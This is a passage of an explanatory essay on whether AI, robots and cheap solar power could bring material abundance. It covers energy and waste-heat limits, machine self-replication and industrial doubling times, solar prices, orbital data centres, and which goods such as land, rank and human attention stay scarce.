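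A recent estimate of what panels on suitable land could supply is far lower. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Quantifies Global Solar Photovoltaic Technical and Economic Potential* (2026) reports a technical potential of about 12,957 petawatt-hours a year. The estimate covers the world's land in one-kilometre squares and takes account of terrain, protected areas and existing land use. Counting only places near roads and settlements where a plant would pay for itself within 15 years reduces the total to 4,990 petawatt-hours. These totals equal about 180,000 and 69,000 watts per person.

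Even the lower figure is thirty times what the average person uses now, enough to run about 3,500 brain-like computers per person. It may still be too high, because solar farms like those in the United States would have to cover about a third of the world's land to produce that much. The figure must be based on either denser panels or building almost everywhere.

### Waste heat

Nuclear fusion or solar panels in space might get around the shortage of land, but people would still have to deal with the heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a toaster or a computer. This waste heat hardly matters at the moment. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

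At 10¹⁶ watts it would matter a great deal. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. To keep a steady temperature, it must radiate the same amount back to space. Another 10¹⁶ watts of heat would increase what it has to radiate by about 8%. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the temperature has to rise by only about a quarter of 8%, or 2%. Balbi and Lingam express this as:

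ΔT / T₀ = (1 + Q / F)^¼ − 1

ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the original temperature, Q is the added heat and F is the absorbed sunlight. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C), and 2% of that is about 5.8 degrees. Physicists who instead use 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates to space, get about 5 degrees.

The true figure would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a climate simulation of the extra heat that the United States and western Europe might release by 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54. Balbi and Lingam also cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 degrees could make the world's biodiversity collapse.

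Shulman treats heat as one of the main limits on industry on Earth. To keep this warming to one degree, before counting feedbacks, governments would have to limit added heat to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, according to the formula. That is about 200,000 watts per person, a fifth of Shulman's figure but nearly ninety times what people use today.

The limit is looser for solar panels on the ground, because most of the sunlight that hits them would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight falls on pale soil that reflects 300 and absorbs 700. A panel laid over it reflects 100 and absorbs 900, of which it turns 250 into electricity. That electricity becomes heat wherever people use it, so all 900 watts end up as heat, 200 more than the bare soil absorbed. The panel therefore adds 0.8 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On darker soil that absorbs 850 watts, it adds only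 50, or 0.2 watts for each watt of electricity.

All the heat from a fusion plant is new to Earth, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. If the plant used steam to turn 40% of that heat into electricity, as many power stations do, it would add 2.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Power beamed down from panels in space adds at least one watt of heat for each watt delivered, because that sunlight would have missed Earth. Panels on the ground usually add less heat than either, though on very bright sand they add nearly as much as beamed power. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal panel, which reflected nothing and wasted nothing, would add 30% as much heat as fuel or nuclear power for the same energy.

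### A millionth of the Sun

Musk wants to avoid both limits by moving the machines off the planet. In a June 2026 conversation about the Kardashev scale, he and SpaceX staff described their goal as a "microsol", a millionth of the Sun's power output (The Singju Post, 2026).

The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a microsol, a millionth of that, is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, as Musk said. His target of one microsol is about two thousand times all the sunlight that reaches Earth and twenty million times what people use now. Each person's share would be 46 billion watts, about a twelfth of the average electricity output of the United States.

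Nobody could use a microsol on Earth. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, that much heat would raise the surface to over 2,100 kelvin, hot enough to melt iron. The machines would have to work in space and send only the results back to Earth, such as the design of a drug. Shulman expects much computing to move off Earth for this reason.

Business Today quotes Musk's claim that a millionth of the Sun's power would give AI "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". At 20 watts per brain, that much power could run more than two billion brains for every person alive. The claim therefore holds for computing power, but a million times the computing power would not necessarily produce a million times the intelligence.

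Musk's near-term plans are tiny by comparison. His team's draft design for an AI satellite would supply an average of 120 kilowatts to its computers, about what one rack of Nvidia chips uses. Its solar panels would produce 250 watts per square metre, roughly twenty times the yield of an American solar farm, because there would be no night, clouds or gaps between rows. Musk hopes to be launching a gigawatt of these satellites a year by the end of 2027 and eventually a terawatt a year, though he told listeners to take the dates "with a grain of salt". At a terawatt a year, reaching a microsol would take 380 million years, so he proposes making panels on the Moon and sending them into space with an electromagnetic launcher. Reaching a microsol depends on whether machines can build more machines, and how quickly.

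Collecting a microsol would take panels with three thousand times the area of Earth's surface, even at a yield of 250 watts per square metre. Cochran suggested that self-copying machines could harvest some of the sunlight that misses Earth, but he was thinking of interstellar probes and remaking Mars. Ending poverty would take far less energy, since a small fraction of the sunlight that already reaches the ground could give everyone as much as the average American uses today.

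### Storage, materials, land and ownership

All these figures are averages over day and night, so they don't show when the power arrives. Someone who uses 2,300 watts needs 32 kilowatt-hours to get through fourteen hours of darkness, about half the capacity of a family electric car's battery. Someone with a million watts would need more than two hundred such batteries, and a cloudy week or a northern winter would take far more. Operators could shift some computing to the sunlit side of the world, but they can't do that with heating or hospitals. In 2025 solar power supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity, a small enough share for other power stations to cover the night. The consultants Kearney, who helped produce the Energy Institute's review, warn in it that grids and storage are not growing as fast as generation.

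Solar farms also need a lot of material. Today's panels are mostly glass and weigh about 11 kilograms per square metre. Enough of them to match the present energy supply would weigh roughly 6 billion tonnes, about as much as the steel the world makes in three years. That would be a large project but not an absurd one. At the same weight per square metre, panels for Shulman's 10¹⁶ watts would weigh about 1.5 trillion tonnes, as much as nearly eight centuries of steel production at today's rate.

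Land is scarce even though there are empty deserts, because people want it for other uses. In the study that pv magazine describes, 38% of the sites had been cropland. Bolinger and Bolinger expect panels and other equipment to become cheaper as developers build more solar farms, but land to become more expensive. A farmer with flat ground near a power line could then collect a growing scarcity rent, like the owner of the village lakeshore.

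Countries also have very different amounts of land per person. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, or 125 square metres each. Solar farms covering the entire country would produce about 1,500 watts per person. Singapore's energy supply is about 20,000 watts per person. Much of that is fuel for passing ships, but Singaporeans would still have to buy solar energy from abroad. Australia has about three people per square kilometre and could in principle produce 4 million watts for each of them.

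The Chinese Academy of Sciences team found that installation costs and electricity prices did more than sunshine to determine where solar power was affordable. The share of land where a plant could pay for itself within 15 years rose from about 25% in 2013 to 75% in 2023 because panels became cheaper. Many sunny places still lack grid connections or investors willing to pay for the panels up front.

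If waste heat became the limit, governments would also have to decide who may release it. Shulman suggests that countries could receive quotas based on population, past economic contribution or both. Equal quotas per person would give an Indian and an American the same allowance, while quotas based on present energy use would give the American ten times as much.

Shulman's figure of a million watts per person is an average, so it would be the same even if one company owned every solar panel on Earth.

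## How fast machines could build more machines and solar panels

Giving everyone as much energy as Americans use would take about 2.9 million square kilometres of solar farms, even if electric machines halved the energy needed. Large solar plants covered less than a hundredth of that area in 2025, and their area would have to double about seven and a half times to reach it. That would take Cochran's machines, which double every six months, under four years, but at one doubling every five years it would take until the 2060s.

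Robots that only assemble solar panels would not do much to speed up the production of machines and panels. Suppose a factory sells a panel for $100 and spends $10 of that on wages and $80 on supplies. Robots on the assembly line could save at most the $10. The $80 buys glass, aluminium, silicon and silver, whose prices include the wages of miners, furnace crews, drivers and the mechanics who repair their equipment. For panels to become nearly free, machines would have to do all of that work, and other machines would have to build those machines cheaply. An industry that could do all this could also build a copy of itself.

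### Copying machines on paper and in the desert

In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, copy itself. He designed it as a pattern on an imaginary grid, where each square changes according to its neighbours. One part of the machine follows a list of instructions to build a new machine, and another part copies the list and gives it to the new machine, which can then do the same. This solved the logical problem but left out physical ones, such as obtaining ore, managing heat and replacing worn bearings, because squares on a grid need no materials or energy and don't wear out.

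In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt tried to design machines that could build copies of themselves in the desert. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they had been looking for a way to lock up carbon dioxide as rock, and realised that nobody could afford to buy enough machinery, so it would have to build itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a plan in which robots 10 to 30 centimetres long would scrape up topsoil, bake it at up to 2,300°C to separate ten common elements, and turn these into solar panels and more robots. The colony would double every three to six months. But Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt never listed what the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip plant were made of, so they had not shown that the colony could make all its own parts.

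That gap matters more than wear does. Cochran got a trillion machines in twenty years by assuming that nothing breaks. If a tenth of the machines wear out every six months, their number grows by a factor of 1.8 (2 × 0.9) in that time instead of doubling, and passes a trillion after about twenty-three and a half years. If four-tenths wear out, the factor is 1.2 and it takes about seventy-six years. If half wear out, the number never grows.

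If nothing wore out but each machine needed a chip from an outside factory that made a million a year, chips would not limit growth for the first nine and a half years. There would then be about 500,000 machines, and the factory could supply chips for only 500,000 more every six months. Twenty years after the start there would be about 11 million machines, and reaching a trillion would take a million years. If a tenth of the machines also wore out every six months, the number would level off at 4.5 million.

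Machines could also lack a skill they need to build more machines. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes shrinking a machine shop from 6,250 kilograms to 50 and replacing the machinist with a robot. A commenter replied that nobody has deployed an AI that can do what machinists do all day, such as changing worn cutting tips and pulling out tangles of metal shavings.

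### How soon a panel repays its energy

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to make. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts this at about one year, for systems that last about twenty. Payback time varies with sunshine. *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021) gives older figures of 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 in Canada.

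The energy payback time limits how fast solar panels could multiply on their own energy. If T is the payback time in years and all the energy goes into making more panels, their number can grow no faster than 1/T a year, and the shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 × T. The factor 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and it is less than 1 because new panels start contributing before the old ones have produced as much energy as was used to make them. A payback time of one year allows a doubling in about eight months. Cochran's six-month doubling time would need a payback time of about 0.72 years, which a sunny country could meet.

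Real growth would be slower. The calculation leaves no energy for consumers to use, and payback figures usually leave out most of the energy that goes into building the factories. They also usually count each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy that a power station would have burned to produce it. This shortens the calculated payback time, but it doesn't apply to a factory that runs only on its own panels.

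### How soon an industry repays its machinery

Damon Binder, a physicist who works for the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, has extended this reasoning to the whole economy in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The series uses input-output tables from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed tables cover 398 sectors in 2017. The series also uses official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out.

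From these, Binder calculates a payback time for each sector. Steel's is about 18 days, which is how long the industry must run to make all the steel needed to build a second steel industry, including the steel in its suppliers' products.

| | Today's fuels | Solar power and electric machines |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
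| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Shortest doubling time for the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The whole economy takes longer than these sectors because each sector must also supply the others. Energy is the slowest sector in both columns, and switching to solar makes it much slower because a solar farm needs far more equipment up front than a gas plant that produces the same power. The economy Cochran envisions would therefore grow less than half as fast with solar power as with fossil fuels.

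The table assumes that machines can do every job, that firms have removed the offices and other things only human workers need, and that construction takes no time. Binder's more cautious main estimate keeps the offices, doubles the equipment needed for mining and fuel, and allows an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. It also assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, that nobody invents anything else, and that all output goes into further growth. The economy then doubles every 1.2 years with plants running as they would in a war, or every nine months if they never stop. If people consume a large part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

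The price of robots affects growth less than one might expect. A robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour saves about $263,000 a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. However, his tables show the doubling time rising from about ten and a half months to eighteen, before accounting for delays and higher mining costs.

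These speeds apply to an economy already built for growth, where construction and machinery make up more than a third of output. Today's economy produces mostly services and consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if it put 13% of its output into the new machines, total output would double in about five years. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Poor people might therefore pay higher prices for several years before goods become abundant.

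Growth could be faster than this. American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with expensive equipment, which makes little sense if robots are cheap. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that using older methods, and building equipment to last only a few years, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. A later part of the series considers replacing today's glass panels with a thin plastic film that lasts one year. In about ten days, the film could generate as much energy as it takes to make it, along with storage and a long power line. The film depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

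A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows fast growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables are good evidence that steel, concrete and machine tools would not hold a robot economy back, but they don't show whether robots will be able to do the work. Binder answers a related doubt: if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until output had grown twentyfold. This works when the missing input is labour, but freed workers could not supply a missing metal. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

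### Solar panels since 1976

These projections can be compared with fifty years of solar panel prices. A panel cost roughly $100 per watt of capacity in 1976, in today's money, and about 9 cents at the end of 2025. Total production has doubled more than twenty times since 1976, and the price has fallen by an average of 26% with each doubling, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), a summary of the industry's technical roadmap. Economists call that percentage the learning rate. The cost of complete installations has fallen 88% since 2010, according to Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026). In 2025 the world spent 11.5% less on solar power than the year before but installed over 15% more, according to *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), so each watt cost almost a quarter less.

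A learning rate measures how much the price falls with each doubling of total production, and doublings take longer as the total grows. *Snapshot 2026* (de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world had nearly 3 terawatts (3,000 gigawatts) of solar capacity at the end of 2025, after adding 698 gigawatts that year. At that pace, the next doubling will take a little over four years and should bring panels down to about 7 cents. Another tenfold fall in price would take between seven and eight doublings, or about 600 terawatts of panels.

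Solar installation is now slowing. The International Energy Agency expects 547 gigawatts of new solar power in 2026, down from 634 gigawatts in 2025 by its own count, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. This would be the first fall in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts and called 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic", according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

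Most of the fall is in China, which in June 2025 stopped guaranteeing solar farms a fixed price. The farms now have to sell their power on the market, and in sunny provinces the price collapses at midday, when every panel is producing. Factories could have made about 1,460 gigawatts of panels in 2025, twice what they shipped, so a lack of manufacturing capacity is not the cause.

Both forecasters expect growth to resume in 2027, but only to 632 or 658 gigawatts a year by 2030. SolarPower Europe, an industry group, forecasts 864 gigawatts, as TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* (2026) reports. If installations stayed at 632 gigawatts a year and panels lasted twenty years, the world's total would level off below 13 terawatts. Even if all those panels were in places as sunny as those American developers choose, they would supply only about a sixth of the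 energy people use now. So without a new source of demand or the kind of automation Binder describes, the industry is not on a path to abundance for everyone.

### Robots in paid work

In January 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would build several thousand Optimus robots that year and have them doing useful things by the end of it. A year later he said that Optimus was still in development and was not doing significant work in Tesla's factories. Other companies have put humanoid robots into paid jobs, mostly moving boxes and loading parts. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots made by the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 2025. They ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year.

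Binder wrote in August 2026 that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but that few yet worked autonomously. Robots are becoming cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for Optimus. But the six-week payback depends on a robot doing a person's whole job, and one that can't may never earn back its $13,500 price.

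Binder argues that the machines' bodies are already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them, so a machine can do skilled work if something skilled controls it. Factories use more than four million industrial robots, but engineers have to program most of them for each task. Binder thinks an AI that could do any remote job could also run a robot. AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and programming that such an AI could exist soon, but as of late 2026 the robots that Cochran's argument depends on do not exist.

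### Casey Handmer's case for much cheaper solar

The physicist Casey Handmer thinks solar power can transform the economy without waiting for such robots. In 2023 he argued that its price would keep falling because demand has almost no limit. Each fall makes solar power worth using for something new, such as heating, desalination or making aluminium, and the extra production brings the price down again. He reasoned that a panel needs only a twentieth of a millimetre of silicon and a tenth of a millimetre of plastic backing, so he expected a complete installation to cost $30,000 per megawatt, or 3 cents a watt, within fifteen years.

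Handmer runs Terraform Industries, which is developing equipment to turn sunlight and air into natural gas. He knows the subject, but he also has a stake in the forecast because his company can succeed only if solar power becomes extremely cheap.

Panels alone still cost three times Handmer's target for a complete installation, and an American solar farm costs 80 cents to $1.60 a watt. Most of that pays for frames, wiring, labour, land and permits, and he expects competition to lower those costs next. His forecast of demand has done worse. He wrote that production was about 450 gigawatts a year and growing by 40 to 50%. At that rate, it would exceed 1,200 gigawatts in 2026, more than twice what forecasters now expect. He also thought developers could not get enough panels, but within two years half the world's panel-making capacity was idle.

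Handmer could still be right about the remedy. Solar farms are losing money because they produce more power at noon than buyers want, and his machines are meant to run on that surplus. It is unclear whether equipment that works for only six or eight hours a day can earn back its cost.

### Shortages and refusals

Now that panels are cheap, other obstacles slow the growth of solar power. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) lists permits, grid connections, congested power lines and the risk that operators will have to switch panels off. Some of these are shortages that money and a few years would end, but others persist because someone has the right to refuse permission.

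Memory chips are in short supply because AI data centres have bought so many. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available capacity, and expects the price of an average smartphone to rise by 29% in 2026. High prices give chipmakers a reason to build more plants, but each takes years. Large transformers, which connect power stations and data centres to the grid, often take two years or more to arrive. Binder leaves such waits out of his growth rates because, he argues, most of the time is spent in a queue that more factories would shorten. Solar power is scarce in the evening, but batteries can store the midday surplus. All three shortages are temporary, though they could recur whenever demand grows faster than factory capacity.

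Silver could become a longer-lasting limit. Solar panels used about 7,200 tonnes in 2025, roughly a fifth of the world's supply, so making ten times as many panels the same way would take twice that supply. Manufacturers are therefore replacing silver with copper. Copper ore has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to 0.5% now, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. These substitutes ease shortages but make equipment somewhat larger or less efficient.

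Building also requires permits and public consent, which robots cannot produce. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Consent partly limits power lines too, because a company that can buy the cable still needs the agreement of everyone along the route. National governments can also keep panel prices high. The United States set a minimum price of 38 cents a watt for imported panels from 4 December 2026, about three times what Europeans pay.

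Binder replies that if one state refuses, the builders will build in a neighbouring one. This is plausible for data centres and factories, which can serve distant customers, but a city that blocks a power line cannot get its electricity from a line somewhere else. In Pakistan, households and small businesses have avoided the problem by putting panels on their own roofs. The country imported more than 50 gigawatts of panels in five years, much of it apparently outside official records.

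### Computing in orbit

Putting AI computers on solar-powered satellites, as Musk proposes, would avoid landowners, power lines and clouds. SpaceX has started to prepare by ordering equipment for making solar cells, according to a headline beside Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026). Google said in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027.

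Cooling is the best-known doubt about running chips in space. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides. SpaceX's 120-kilowatt draft satellite would need roughly 100 square metres of radiator alongside 480 square metres of solar panels, which is heavy but possible. Radiation can also damage chips. Google exposed some of its own chips to a proton beam and found that the memory was the most sensitive part, though it withstood nearly three times the dose expected in five years. Repair may be a harder problem, because nobody is there to replace a failed chip.

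Launching the satellites is a bigger obstacle. SpaceX has assumed that each tonne of satellite will supply 100 kilowatts. Satellites supplying a gigawatt would then weigh 10,000 tonnes and fill a hundred rockets carrying 100 tonnes each. Adding a terawatt a year, as Musk eventually wants, would take about 270 launches a day. At $1,500 a kilogram, close to the lowest price customers have been able to get, launch alone would cost $15 a watt. An American solar farm costs about $3 to $6 for each watt it supplies on average, before storage. Launch prices would have to fall below about $600 a kilogram to compete with the most expensive of those farms, even if the satellites were free. Google's researchers think prices could reach $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s.

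Cheap energy is also a weak reason to put data centres in space, since Binder puts electricity at only about 4% of an AI data centre's revenue. The stronger reason is to avoid the queues and voter opposition on Earth. SpaceX would still need permission, and in January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission to approve up to a million satellites. It would also need memory chips for them from the same few manufacturers that cannot meet demand on Earth.

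## What stays scarce when manufactured goods become cheap

Even if machines made everything else almost free, people would still have to decide who gets a satellite licence, a home in a particular place, a rank above their neighbours or a seat in parliament. More factories would end a shortage of memory chips, but no factory can make these things.

### Land, rank, attention, minerals and authority

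Robots can build more flats on a plot, or a railway that shortens the trip from a distant suburb to the centre, so the supply of well-placed homes can grow, but much more slowly than the supply of refrigerators. The economists Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger traced house prices in fourteen rich countries back to 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices barely rose until the mid-twentieth century, then rose steeply. Higher land prices, rather than building costs, accounted for about four-fifths of that steep rise.

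AI might weaken this trend. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a house gets its value from being near other people, and that living close together may matter less for production once machines do the work. People with no office to go to could live anywhere, though many would presumably still choose to live near their friends or the sea.

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, which can grow for everyone, and a positional part, where one person gets ahead only if another falls behind. Standing on tiptoe helps one spectator see a parade, but if the whole crowd does it, everyone is less comfortable and no one sees better. Hirsch thought much of education worked this way. If employers hire the best-qualified tenth of applicants, a second degree helps only until the other applicants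 have one too. He also classed country cottages and quiet suburbs as positional goods, because they lose their appeal as more people move in. As a society grows richer, he argued, people spend more of their income competing for positional goods that most of them can't get.

People will even pay more for a product when they know others can't have it. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment he ran with Kristóf Madarász. Some participants learned that the experimenters would bar a random group of people from getting a product, and they offered roughly twice as much for the same product. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In the published paper, Imas and Madarász calculate that a monopolist can earn more by turning some buyers away at random than by selling at one price to anyone willing to pay it. A company whose robots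 could supply everyone might therefore exclude some buyers to increase its profit.

Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, replies that people need not all compete on a single scale. If a hundred people all want to be the best chess player in town, only one can succeed, but if they spread out over twenty contests, including baking, fishing and singing, twenty of them can come first. This helps as long as people care about doing well in their own contest and don't start ranking the contests.

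Personal attention is limited because each hour of one-to-one attention takes an hour of someone else's time, so people can't, on average, receive more than they give. A rich man can have five people look after him only because others do without. Economic growth can't change this unless people accept machines as company.

Minerals are different because cheaper labour makes more of them worth mining. Suppose a tonne of metal costs 10 coins to extract from a rich deposit and 30 from a poor one, and buyers need the output of both. The price settles at 30, and the owner of the rich deposit collects a scarcity rent of 20. If machines cut both costs to a tenth, the price falls to 3 and the rent to 2. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after inflation. All five did, and Ehrlich paid him $576.07. The bet made Simon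 well known for his optimism about resources, but it is weak evidence about any one decade, because Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods.

Some authority is scarce only because a government limits it. The metal plate that licensed a New York taxi cost a few dollars to make, but because the city issued only about 13,000, buyers paid more than $1 million for one in 2014. Drivers using apps such as Uber then got round the limit, and the price fell by over 80% within a few years. Governments can't make political power less scarce by lifting a limit, because a country has only one president, and each of a million voters has only a millionth of the say. The economist Phil Trammell told Patel that he expects people to keep jobs such as judge and legislator only for a while, since political systems run by AI could outcompete the others. That would transfer power without increasing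 the total amount.

### Baumol's cost effect

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol tried to explain why concerts and plays kept getting more expensive. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour than one did then. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or too few people will become musicians.

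Suppose a worker can make one lamp an hour, or work as a nurse and make one home visit an hour. Both jobs pay 20 coins an hour, so a lamp and a visit each cost 20 coins. A household that earns 800 coins a week buys twenty of each. Then better machines let each worker make ten lamps an hour, and the price of a lamp falls to 2 coins. A visit still costs 20, so it now costs as much as ten lamps, although the nurse works as before. If the household now buys forty lamps for 80 coins, it has 720 left, enough for thirty-six visits. Visits then take up 90% of its spending, up from 50%.

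Economists often call this effect "Baumol's cost disease", but the household has more visits and more lamps than it used to, and visits have become expensive only relative to lamps.

Imas notes that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more. He cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three-quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes, because people want different things as they get richer. Changes in relative prices, which Baumol stressed, account for about a quarter.

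The nurse in the example earns 20 coins an hour because she could earn as much making lamps. Under full automation, the lamp factory employs nobody, so her employer no longer has to match its wage. Her pay then depends on how much people with money will pay for a human visitor, and on whether they would be just as happy with a robot.

### Song's model of rent

How much people spend on a good depends on how much of it they buy as well as on its price. If the household had bought two hundred of the cheap lamps, it would still have spent 400 coins on lamps and had nothing extra for nurses. The number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold. Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that spending on computing has nonetheless become a smaller share of the economy. But Patel also notes that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent in June 2026 than it had three years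 earlier, because better AI models had made each hour of computing more useful.

Song (2026) shows why total spending matters in the September preprint *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*. The model economy has a fixed amount of general resources, M. People can turn these into machine-made goods or consume them directly, which the model counts as other consumption. There is also a fixed good, such as the village lakeshore, whose owners charge rent. People put weight b on the fixed good and weight g on other consumption. Song's main result follows in four steps.

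1. People divide their money so that the last coin does them as much good in one use as in another. In this model, one more coin is worth b divided by what a person already spends on the fixed good, or g divided by what the person already spends on other consumption. The two are equal when spending on the fixed good is b/g times spending on other consumption.
2. Everyone has the same b and g, so the ratio also holds for the whole economy. Total rent is b/g times total other consumption.
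3. Rent passes from tenants to owners without using up any resources. So whatever does not go into machine-made goods goes into other consumption, which equals M minus spending on machine-made goods.
4. Putting the third step into the second gives:

rent on the fixed good = (b/g) × (M − spending on machine-made goods)

With M = 100 and equal weights, b/g is 1, and the equation gives these results:

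| | Spending on machine-made goods | Other consumption | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine-made goods get cheaper | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| They get cheaper, and people soon have enough | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| They get cheaper, and people buy more to match | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The second row adds up to 190, almost twice M, because the owners of the lakeshore receive the rent as income and spend it again. Rent rises from 29% of all income to 47%, and would reach half if machine-made goods became free. People who own no lakeshore would then have all the goods they wanted, but would pay a large part of their income to those who do.

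The second and third rows differ in how people respond to lower prices. If the price halves and people buy less than twice as much, spending falls and rent rises. Song simulated an economy in which each person has 10 units of resources and machines become 100,000 times as productive. When people tired of machine-made goods quickly, the price of the fixed good rose by 7.1 units. When they tired of them slowly, it fell by 3.7 units, because they put nearly all their resources into buying more machine-made goods. At the point in between where spending on those goods held steady, the price of the fixed good did not change.

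M stays fixed in these examples, but robots and solar panels could increase it. If M rose to 1,000 and people still spent 60% of it on machine-made goods, rent would rise from 40 to 400. That would still be 40% of income, but renting a house on the lakeshore would take ten times as many resources.

Song also calculates how much of the fixed good, the lakeshore, each person gets to use. With equal weights, each person's share is the average of their share of its ownership and their share of the money left after everyone has bought machine-made goods. If a merchant has 80% of that money and owns 20% of the lakeshore, and a farmer has the reverse, each uses half of the lakeshore. If ownership is then divided equally, the merchant's use rises to 65% and the farmer's falls to 35%. Dividing land equally therefore helps poorer people only if they did not already own most of it.

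A fixed supply doesn't guarantee a rent. If demand is fixed and better software gets more work out of each computer, the rent on a fixed stock of computers falls almost to zero. The rent lasts only if there is a firm limit on how much work the computers can do and customers always want more.

The model assumes that sellers compete until prices equal costs, which was not true of the village with one bakery. It also assumes that nobody can add to the supply of the fixed good, so it overstates the rise in rents wherever builders can build more. It leaves out contests for status and any political influence that ownership brings. All of Song's numbers come from simulations, not from data about real cities. Song used AI tools for much of the algebra and writes that people must still check the proofs by hand, which readers can do for the four steps above.

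### Will people want a human?

Song's equation leaves open whether people will tire of machine-made goods, and two economists disagreed about this on Patel's podcast in June 2026. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks demand for human company could keep many people in work. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects machines to keep inventing things that people would rather buy.

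Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It covers goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, and it includes the work of doctors as well as ballet dancers. A machine could take over a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies, but not the conversations with patients. The doctor still has a job if patients would pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. By his count, teaching, care, hospitality and similar work already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

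Imas's main experimental evidence comes from a study with Graelin Mandel in which people bid real money for physical art prints. The researchers varied how many copies existed and whether they told bidders that a person had made the print or that AI had been involved. According to Imas, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. He concludes that people think of anything AI makes as something it could make again.

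On the podcast he said that the numbers of copies were one and 500, and that each bidder saw only one version. He also said that the number of copies made no difference to the AI prints, which doesn't quite match the 21% in his essay. He didn't say in either account how many people took part.

Other research is less encouraging for human artists. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment in which 654 people read a story and some knew that AI had written it. Those who knew found the story less authentic and less evocative, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). About 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI writing, but both groups offered to give up the same amount of their own fee to read the ending.

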